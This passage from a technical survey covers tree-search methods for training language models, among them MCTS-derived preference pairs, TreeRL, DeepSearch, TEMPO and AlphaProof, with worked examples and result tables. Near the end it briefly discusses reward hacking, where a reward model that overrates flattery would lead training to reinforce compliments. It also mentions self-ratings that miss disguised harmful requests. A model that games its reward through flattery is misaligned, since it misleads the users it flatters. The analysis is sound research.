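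The trees also supplied training data for a process reward model. Beam search guided by this model raised Llama's StrongReject score to 0.94, about the same as Claude 3.5's.

*COMPASS* (2026) extends step-level safety training to agents that search for information over many steps. It finds the first risky step in an agent's work and pairs it with a safe alternative from the same point, so that training targets the mistake itself rather than the harmful final response it leads to. The model is trained in two stages on a mix of safety and ordinary tasks to limit the loss of general ability.

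### A second language model in place of the search

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search*, replaced the search with a second language model. They start from Grill and colleagues' result that AlphaZero's visit shares approach the probabilities $y(a)=\lambda\pi(a)/(\alpha-Q(a))$. Rearranging this formula for two moves from the same text removes the unknown $\alpha$:

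$$Q(a)-Q(b)=\lambda\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{y(b)}-\frac{\pi(a)}{y(a)}\right)$$

We can check the formula against the earlier example. The policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the exact solution gives them 0.34 and 0.59, and $\lambda$ is 0.32. The formula puts B's value $0.32\,(0.6/0.34-0.3/0.59)\approx0.40$ above A's, which matches the difference between B's estimate of 0.6 and A's of 0.2. The formula recovers a difference in value from two sets of probabilities, much as DPO recovers a reward from the probabilities of two language models.

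The method, IT-PO, trains one model with DPO to act as $\pi$ and a second to act as $y$. The second model also learns from preference pairs, with a loss that compares tokens in the labelled answers with alternatives the model samples at the same positions. The two models then produce new answers, rank them using their own probabilities, and add the clearest pairs to the DPO training data. This avoids a learned value function but requires memory for a second language model.

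The link to AlphaZero is looser than the title suggests. The paper's bound on the difference between the visit shares and the exact solution is about 0.5 with 50 branches and 50 simulations, which guarantees very little. The second model also learns from labelled preferences without running simulations, so it can reproduce the form of a search's choices but doesn't learn from look-ahead.

Chen, Lai and colleagues tested preference training on the Anthropic HH dialogues with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Accuracy measures agreement with the human choices, and entropy measures the variety of 25 sampled replies. TDPO2 is a token-level version of DPO.

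| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3% | 4.92 |
| IT-PO, first model | 67.8% | 4.56 |
| IT-PO, second model | 69.1% | 5.32 |

The second model did best on both measures, but its lead over TDPO2 in accuracy is small. When GPT-4 compared replies, the two IT-PO models after one round were about as good as DPO and a similar baseline and well below the token-level methods, but they improved greatly over five rounds. Much of the gain may therefore come from repeated training on new pairs, which other methods could use too.

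The preference tests did not use actual tree search. On mathematics, the second model scored 53.2% on GSM8K, compared with 51.9% for TS-LLM's MCTS-α, and 67.6% on Game24, compared with 63.3%. With Qwen1.5-32B on the harder MATH problems, it scored 39.8%, compared with 36.0% for MCTS-α. Replacing the second model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama still gave 37.9%.

### Trees compared with independent samples

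Xie and colleagues' whole-answer baseline is the most direct test of what a tree adds, because it used a comparable amount of computation. The benefit was usually small. Compared with this baseline, training on step pairs scored 1.0 point higher on GSM8K, or about 13 problems, and 0.7 points lower on MATH. It scored about 1 point higher on ARC-Challenge and SciQ and 12 points higher on CommonsenseQA, where training the model to answer without reasoning did even better.

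STAIR's comparison is narrower because its whole-answer pairs and step pairs came from the same search trees. After one round with equal numbers of training examples, the model trained on step pairs scored 0.70 on StrongReject, and the one trained on whole-answer pairs scored 0.67. Repeating the search with an updated model made a larger difference. Three rounds reached 0.88, while one round with all the prompts reached 0.73.

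The differences may be small partly because DPO can learn something about individual steps from whole answers. Its loss sums log-probability ratios over all the tokens, so a mistake that recurs in many rejected answers will tend to become less probable. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can in theory assign credit to individual tokens in this way.

Step pairs can take a lot of computation to produce. A program that compares six candidates at each of eight steps, and estimates each candidate's value from eight separate rollouts, would generate about as much text as 170 complete answers. Taking the best and worst candidate at each step would give only eight pairs. MCTS reduces the computation because each simulation updates every node above it, but the value estimates for rarely visited branches are very uncertain.

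A program could take more pairs from the same tree, since six siblings make 15 pairs and 20 make 190, but many of these pairs would be nearly the same. *MASPRM* (2025), which trains a reward model for groups of cooperating agents, keeps at most eight pairs per tree for this reason.

Some methods obtain similar data without a tree. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes Step-DPO, which uses a stronger language model to identify good and bad steps. *OffSeeker* (2026) samples complete attempts at research tasks and has a language model score them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. This is simpler than tree search, but it relies on a language model that can evaluate long attempts.

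Two recent methods for reducing false statements about images use trees differently. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) uses MCTS to find good reasoning for the preferred side of each pair. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes step pairs and whole-answer pairs from each tree, and it builds new trees after every update, so more of the search results go into the training data.

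### When the tree's values are wrong

Errors in estimated values can reverse a preference label, most often when the two true values are close. Suppose two steps lead to a correct answer 60% and 50% of the time, and the program estimates these rates by completing the solution eight times from each step. Among the pairs that don't tie, 31% will have the wrong label. If the true rates are 80% and 40%, only about 2% will.

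This supports STAIR's minimum gap in value, and *DEPO* (2025) similarly leaves a margin between the agent attempts it labels desirable and those it labels undesirable. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead favors pairs with gaps below 0.15 in its second training phase, because these pairs teach finer distinctions. That makes sense only if the scores are accurate enough to rank such similar answers.

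A minimum gap doesn't remove every error, because choosing the highest and lowest estimates tends to select those with large errors. If six steps have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by 0.25 on average.

DPO can also give wrong labels extra weight, because its updates are strongest for pairs where the policy's ranking disagrees with the label. If other data has trained the policy to prefer the better of two steps with 90% probability, a reversed label for that pair gets nine times the weight that a correct one would. Xie and colleagues' softened labels limit this effect, provided the visit counts are more reliable than the values.

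Self-evaluation is a likely source of such errors. Xie and colleagues measured how well the policy's ratings separated correct from incorrect solutions, on a scale where random guessing scores 50. On MATH, the ratings scored 76.6 when the prompt included an example answer and 48.1 when it didn't. Reference solutions also raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%, which helps explain why results were better with them.

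STAIR's models rate their own answers for safety and helpfulness without a reference answer. If a model fails to recognize a disguised harmful request, it may rate a dangerous answer as both safe and helpful, and the steps that led to it will receive a higher reward. Later rounds use the updated model's ratings, so they could reinforce the mistake. The gains on separate jailbreak tests suggest that such errors didn't dominate during the three rounds.

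## Tree search inside reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In mathematics and programming, a program can often judge an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests. Using these judgments as rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy answers each training problem several times, the program scores the answers, and the training algorithm immediately updates the policy. The search-and-distil cycles described earlier instead collected a large set of search results before each round of fine-tuning. Several groups have put tree search inside the RLVR loop, most of them without a trained value model.

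### Comparing answers within a group

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced at the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

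If a right answer gets reward 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight answers are right, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update makes every token in the right answers more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on the size of each change, as in PPO. The group's average reward replaces the critic's prediction used in PPO.

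GRPO has two weaknesses that tree search might fix. It gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether the token belongs to a good step or a mistake. It also gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong, because all the advantages are zero. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of including a correct one.

GRPO became well known through *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where training on checkable rewards raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods without a critic now dominate, and that nearly all of them assign credit based on the rewards of finished answers.

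### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

Guo and colleagues also tried MCTS and describe it in a short section on unsuccessful attempts. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags so the search could branch between steps. A value model trained beforehand guided the search for answers to training problems. They then trained the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process, much as in TS-LLM.

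They give two reasons why this didn't scale. First, text offers exponentially more continuations than chess offers moves. They limited how many times the search could extend each node, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, the value model guides every step, and training one to judge small steps accurately is hard. Without a better value model, the next round of search doesn't improve, and AlphaZero's cycle stalls.

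Both problems match results from smaller experiments. TS-LLM's narrow trees often left out every good first step, and PPO's critics were close to guessing when they ranked alternative steps. Guo and colleagues give no figures for their attempt, so it isn't clear how far it fell short or how much computation it used. They report that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can improve answers at inference, but they failed to get repeated improvement from the model's own searches.

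### Branching at improbable tokens

TreeRL avoids the second problem by estimating values from finished, checked answers. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, begin with several complete answers to a problem. In each answer, the program finds the tokens to which the policy had given the lowest probability, leaving out those near the end. It returns to the text just before each of these tokens and has the policy write new continuations to the end. Common branching points include "Since", "But" and "wait", where the reasoning may change direction. (Hou and colleagues call their measure entropy, but their formula is the surprisal of the chosen token.)

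In the main experiments, the policy writes six answers and branches at two points in each, with two new continuations per point. That gives five answers per tree and 30 in all. A branch that starts halfway through an answer needs only half as many new tokens, so the 30 answers should take about as many tokens as 18 independent ones. The measured average was 22,268 tokens per problem, compared with 19,858 for 16 independent answers.

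Hou and colleagues measured how often at least one answer was correct on 500 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The tree reached 56.9% and the 16 independent answers 52.4%. Branching at random points reached 54.8% with slightly more tokens, so the choice of branching points accounts for only part of the gain. In a larger search, the tree reached 71.0% with 77,768 tokens, while 64 independent answers reached 67.4% with 79,367. The searches that Yu, Li and Wang studied lost coverage because they discarded promising partial solutions, whereas TreeRL completes every branch. Hou and colleagues found that standard MCTS did worse than independent sampling with the same amount of compute.

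The value of a step, $V(s)$, is the share of correct answers among those that pass through it. Its credit is

$$R(s)=\frac{\big(V(s)-V(\text{root})\big)+\big(V(s)-V(\text{parent})\big)}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $V(\text{root})$ is the share of correct answers for the whole problem and $n(s)$ is the number of answers that contain the step. The first difference compares the step with an average attempt, and the second compares it with the text just before it. Dividing by $\sqrt{n(s)}$ keeps shared steps, which appear in several training sequences, from having too much influence.

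Suppose 12 of the 30 answers are right, so the root's value is 0.4. In one tree, three of the five answers are right, so the opening they share has a value of 0.6. At the first branching point, the original continuation leads to three right answers, and each of the two new ones leads to a wrong answer. The original continuation gets a credit of $(0.6+0.4)/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, and each new one gets $-0.4-0.6=-1$. The shared opening gets only $(0.2+0.2)/\sqrt5\approx0.18$. The training signal is therefore strongest after the answers separate.

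The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and one programming test. "Independent samples" means the same kind of training with 16 separate answers per problem.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Independent samples | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

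TreeRL did better with all three models, but it also trained on 30 answers per problem instead of 16. When Hou and colleagues trained the Qwen 14B model on only 16 answers from each set of trees, its average was about 41.3%, no better than with independent samples. In this test, the tree helped mainly by supplying more training answers for nearly the same number of generated tokens. Step-level credit also helped, since leaving out the comparison with the parent step lowered the score by 1.3 points.

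More answers also require more computation in the update. Generation took about twice as long as independent sampling because branching can't begin until the first answers are complete. Independent sampling could have produced roughly twice as many answers in the same time, which might have closed much of the gap.

### Searching only the hard problems

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the other weakness of GRPO, the groups with no right answer. It starts from Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B v2, a model that had almost stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model answers each training problem four times, and DeepSearch typically keeps the problems with a success rate below 25%, meaning that none of the four answers was right. It then runs a full tree search on these problems. If the search finds a correct solution to a problem that the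 policy still can't solve reliably, DeepSearch stores the solution and later trains on it together with new ordinary samples instead of searching again.

The search works on reasoning steps and has no trained value model. From a chosen node, the policy proposes several next steps and continues until it reaches final answers or the depth limit, and a program checks the results. To choose where to expand next, the search compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree instead of descending from the root. The score is higher for nodes whose parents have done well, with a small bonus for depth. The search still uses UCT, the rule without policy probabilities that RAP used, to choose between steps that follow the same text.

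A correct solution adds credit to each of its steps, with more for later steps. In a four-step solution, the steps gain 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If an expansion finds no correct solution, the program picks the wrong solution the policy was most confident about and subtracts credit from the steps along its path. Choosing a wrong solution at random instead lowered final accuracy by about 0.9 points.

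A step that has led to a correct solution keeps its credit no matter how many later attempts through it fail. A step with one success and nine failures can therefore score the same as a step with one success and no failures. This makes sense if the aim is to reinforce rare solutions to hard problems, but because the credit doesn't estimate the chance of success, it would be a poor guide to which step usually works.

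Wu and colleagues compared DeepSearch with continued ordinary training from the same model. Accuracy is the average over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Steps | GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary RLVR with KL penalty | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary RLVR with KL penalty | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
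| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

With about the same number of GPU hours, DeepSearch gained 1.25 points, while ordinary training gained 0.08. DeepSearch used about 6.5 times as much computation per training sample, so at this stage a few samples with search evidently improved the model more than many ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues also claim that DeepSearch was 72 times more efficient than the training of the Nemotron model. That comparison isn't fair, because it sets DeepSearch's 330 hours against the 24,000 hours it took to produce the model DeepSearch started from. The 5.7-fold gain over the longest continued training run is more meaningful.

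The gain also depended on details other than the search. The first version of DeepSearch, with a simpler credit rule, lowered accuracy to 60.27%. With the new credit rule, accuracy was 61.38% when every step received the same credit and 61.85% when each step received its own. Changes to advantage normalization and node selection account for the rest of the gain. None of the main comparisons removes the tree while keeping the selection of hard problems and the stored solutions, so it is uncertain how much of the 1.25-point gain came from the search itself.

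Search was also slow. On very hard problems, one tree took about 18 minutes on average, compared with nearly 20 minutes using UCT from the root. Running search on every problem would have been impractical, so the choice of problems is important.

### Values from ordinary samples

A group of GRPO answers already forms a tree if some of them begin with the same tokens. TEMPO, a method by Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, uses this tree without running a search. The value of any opening is the average reward of the answers that share it, and a token's advantage becomes

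$$A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The value does not change at tokens where no answers diverge, so the formula reduces to GRPO there. Suppose four of eight answers are right. Five answers, including all four right ones, begin with "Let", and the other three begin with "We". The value rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after "Let" and falls to 0 after "We". In a right answer, "Let" has an advantage of 1.6 instead of GRPO's 1, and "We" has −2 instead of −1. If the wrong answer that begins with "Let" diverges from the other four at a later token, the value falls from 0.8 to 0 and that token has an advantage of −2.6.

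Over a whole answer, the changes in value add up to $r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)$. TEMPO therefore counts the answer's result, which GRPO already gives to every token, once more at the branching tokens. This helps if the answers separate at important decisions. But independent samples share a branch only while they match token for token. If two answers agreed on each next token 90% of the time, they would share their first 20 tokens only 12% of the time and their first 50 tokens 0.5% of the time. Many of the separations are probably early differences in wording, and with so few answers in each branch, a harmless word can get a lot of credit or blame by chance.

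Even so, the reported gains are larger than TreeRL's. Tran and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on MATH and, separately, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model and method | MATH | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, PPO | 81.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 82.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TEMPO | 87.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, TEMPO | 91.0% | 79.2% |

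TEMPO also led on four tests from outside the training sets, although its largest lead on these, 7.5 points on the AMC23 competition, amounts to three of 40 problems. According to the version published in the Findings of ACL 2026, training took a comparable amount of time to the other methods. If the results hold for larger models, a developer could get some of the benefit of a tree with almost no extra training time.

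TEMPO uses the branches that its samples happen to form, while other methods create branches deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, describes TreePO, which generates answers as a tree with shared openings and compares each answer with its subgroup at every depth. VinePPO also starts its rollouts from chosen points, so its estimates don't depend on two answers sharing an opening by chance.

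### A small AlphaZero-style experiment

The methods above drop the trained value model, but Ayush Tambde kept one in an experiment he described in *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO*, a March 2026 post on his personal website. He added a small value network to Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and trained the model with PPO on the reasoning that MCTS found. The trained model answers without a search.

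According to AI Paper Delta's summary of the post, Tambde first tried GSM8K, where MCTS and GRPO differed very little. He then switched to Countdown, a puzzle like Game24 but with a given target instead of 24. The distilled model solved 11.3% of the puzzles, averaged over 16 attempts at each. A model trained with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, solved 8.4%, a best-of-N baseline 7.7%, and the original model 3.1%.

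Each move in the search was a whole reasoning step, because branching on tokens wasted simulations on choices such as "but" or "however". Several searches shared one tree, with a temporary penalty on paths already in use to keep them apart. Rewarding only exact answers made training unstable, so Tambde used a graded reward that depends on the distance between the result $p$ and the target $t$:

$$r=1-2\min\!\left(\frac{|t-p|}{t},\,1\right)$$

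A result of 45 for a target of 50 earns 0.8, although it may be no closer to a solution than a result of 20. The test still counted only exact answers.

In a discussion of the post, Tambde confirmed that MCTS used more computation than GRPO to produce each training sample, so the other methods could have trained on more samples with the same computation. The experiment also tested only one small model, and Tambde chose the puzzle after finding little difference on GSM8K. Still, the pattern fits TS-LLM's results, where search helped far more on Game24 than on GSM8K.

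Tambde also suggests that DeepSeek failed because it chose UCT instead of PUCT, an explanation he credits to Finbarr Timbers in the opening of his post, as quoted on Feedbagel. UCT gives an unvisited branch an unlimited bonus, so it tries every option once before trying any twice. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, that would use up the whole search at the first position, while PUCT starts with the tokens to which the policy assigns high probability.

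This argument is convincing for tokens but weaker for reasoning steps. If the policy proposes only a handful of steps, it rarely includes improbable ones, and trying each step once is practical. DeepSearch used UCT to choose among such steps and still improved its model. Guo and colleagues also don't name the selection rule in their short account, and a better rule wouldn't have fixed their value model.

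### AlphaProof and exact checking

The best evidence that AlphaZero's full method can work with a language model comes from formal mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. A state is the list of statements still to prove, and an action is a tactic, a short command that simplifies a statement or splits it into parts. One network proposes tactics and predicts how many more the proof will need, and a tree search uses both outputs. When a tactic splits a statement, every part needs a proof, so the search scores that position by its hardest part.

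AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on those before trying the original again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days of computation, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

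Exact checking eases both difficulties that Guo and colleagues reported. Lean rejects an invalid tactic immediately, so the search wastes no simulations below it. After a valid tactic, Lean returns what remains to be proved, which is a much clearer state than half a page of informal reasoning. The value model still has to be learned, but it trains on outcomes that contain no scoring errors. A larger search may still fail to find a proof, but any proof that Lean accepts is correct unless the checker has a fault.

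Checking proofs in Lean also removes the need for an answer key. An ordinary RLVR program compares a solution's final answer with a known one, such as 24, so it accepts a solution that reaches 24 by faulty reasoning. Lean needs only the statement to check a proof. Even a problem that was mistranslated into Lean can be useful for training, because a proof of the mistranslated statement is still valid.

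AlphaProof's result doesn't isolate the effect of tree search, because the enormous training set and the problem variants also contributed. Models can reach this level without formal search. In July 2025, Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal score at that year's Olympiad for a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

### What carries over to preference rewards

These methods could also run on a preference reward. GRPO needs only a score for each answer, and TreeRL and TEMPO could average reward-model scores over the answers that share an opening. Averaging would cancel some of the random error in the scores, but not an error that all the answers share. If a reward model overrates flattery and one branch opens with a compliment, every answer below it scores too highly, and step-level credit would reinforce the compliment more precisely than GRPO would. Hou and colleagues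 call their signals inherently resistant to reward hacking, but that resistance depends on checking the answers at the ends of the branches.

Searching the hardest prompts for a rare success is the idea least likely to carry over to tasks without known answers. Suppose a scorer accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If half the policy's answers are good, 99% of the accepted answers are good. If only one answer in 1,000 is good, only 9% of the accepted answers are good, and a method that stores and trains on them would learn mostly from bad answers. DeepSearch can look for rare solutions because checking against a known answer makes false acceptances uncommon.

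Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, four replies with rewards of 1.70, 1.71, 1.72 and 1.73 get the same advantages as replies with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a reward model, differences of 0.01 are probably noise, yet the policy would learn from them as strongly as from large ones. DeepSearch subtracts the average without dividing, which would keep such differences small. TEMPO and DeepSearch also omit the KL penalty, and TreeRL sets it close to zero. That is reasonable when a program checks the answers, but training on a reward model would require restoring the penalty.

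Sean Goedecke doubts on his blog that MCTS will produce superhuman writers or planners, because no one can judge a response's persuasiveness during training the way they can judge a chess move. A reward model can only estimate it. Even open-ended writing has some checkable requirements, such as format, and Yang and colleagues include rules of this kind among the possible rewards. *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* uses MCTS to improve both the policy and the reward model for open-domain questions, and gets better results with extra computation at inference.

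Using tree search when training on checkable problems doesn't seem to improve general helpfulness more than training on independent samples does. On Arena-Hard, which compares replies to 500 difficult chat prompts, TreeRL scored 71.8% and training on independent samples scored 72.2%. The score before reinforcement learning was 57.5%, so training on checked answers improved chat with or without the tree.
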